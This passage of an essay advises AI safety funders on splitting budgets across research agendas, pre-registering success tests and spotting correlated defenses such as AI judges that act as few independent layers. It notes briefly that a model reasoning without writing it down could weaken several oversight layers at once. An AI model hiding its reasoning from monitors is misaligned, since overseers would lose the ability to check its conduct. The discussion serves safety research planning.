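- Researchers finish the agenda's weakest part, or show that it is much easier than they thought.
- Developers commit to a pause long enough for the remaining work.
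- One new ability, such as reasoning without writing it down, weakens several layers at once.
- Other projects can use the agenda's intermediate results even if it never finishes.

A funder should write down such tests before the results arrive, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of the format. In February 2026 the company set a goal of being at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It stated a deadline of January 1, 2027, a measure of success and "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It recorded the goal as complete in October. An entry for a research agenda should also state what the funder will do if the agenda misses its deadline.

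### How a division goes wrong

**Counting near-duplicates as diversity.** A funder with grants in ten areas may have only two or three separate bets. In Yang's tests, all four AI judges together were equivalent to about 1.65 independent layers. The number of grants, or of categories in a review, doesn't show how many bets are separate. Grouping projects by the conditions that would defeat them gives a better idea, and a funder who finds eight projects in one group can cut the weakest few and lose little protection.

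Splitting a budget can leave every team too small to produce a working defense, as the comparison of one strong program with three weaker ones showed. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, the Alignment Project's average grant pays for three years of one person's work. That may be plenty for testing a monitor or proving a single result, but it is far too little for all the parts of an all-or-nothing agenda. A fund that wants to support such an agenda has to award several linked grants or make an exception to its usual limit. Offering a tenth of what an agenda needs, as a compromise between supporters and critics, is often worse than either funding it fully or declining.

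An all-or-nothing agenda can be kept alive after its weakest part has failed, because researchers on the other parts can go on publishing good results for years, and each result looks like progress. Suppose three of four parts have a 90% chance of success and the fourth drops from 60% to 2%. The chance that all four succeed falls from 44% to about 1.5%, although three-quarters of the staff have noticed no change. The funder should then disregard the money already spent and either pay for a new approach to the fourth part or keep only the work that is useful by itself.
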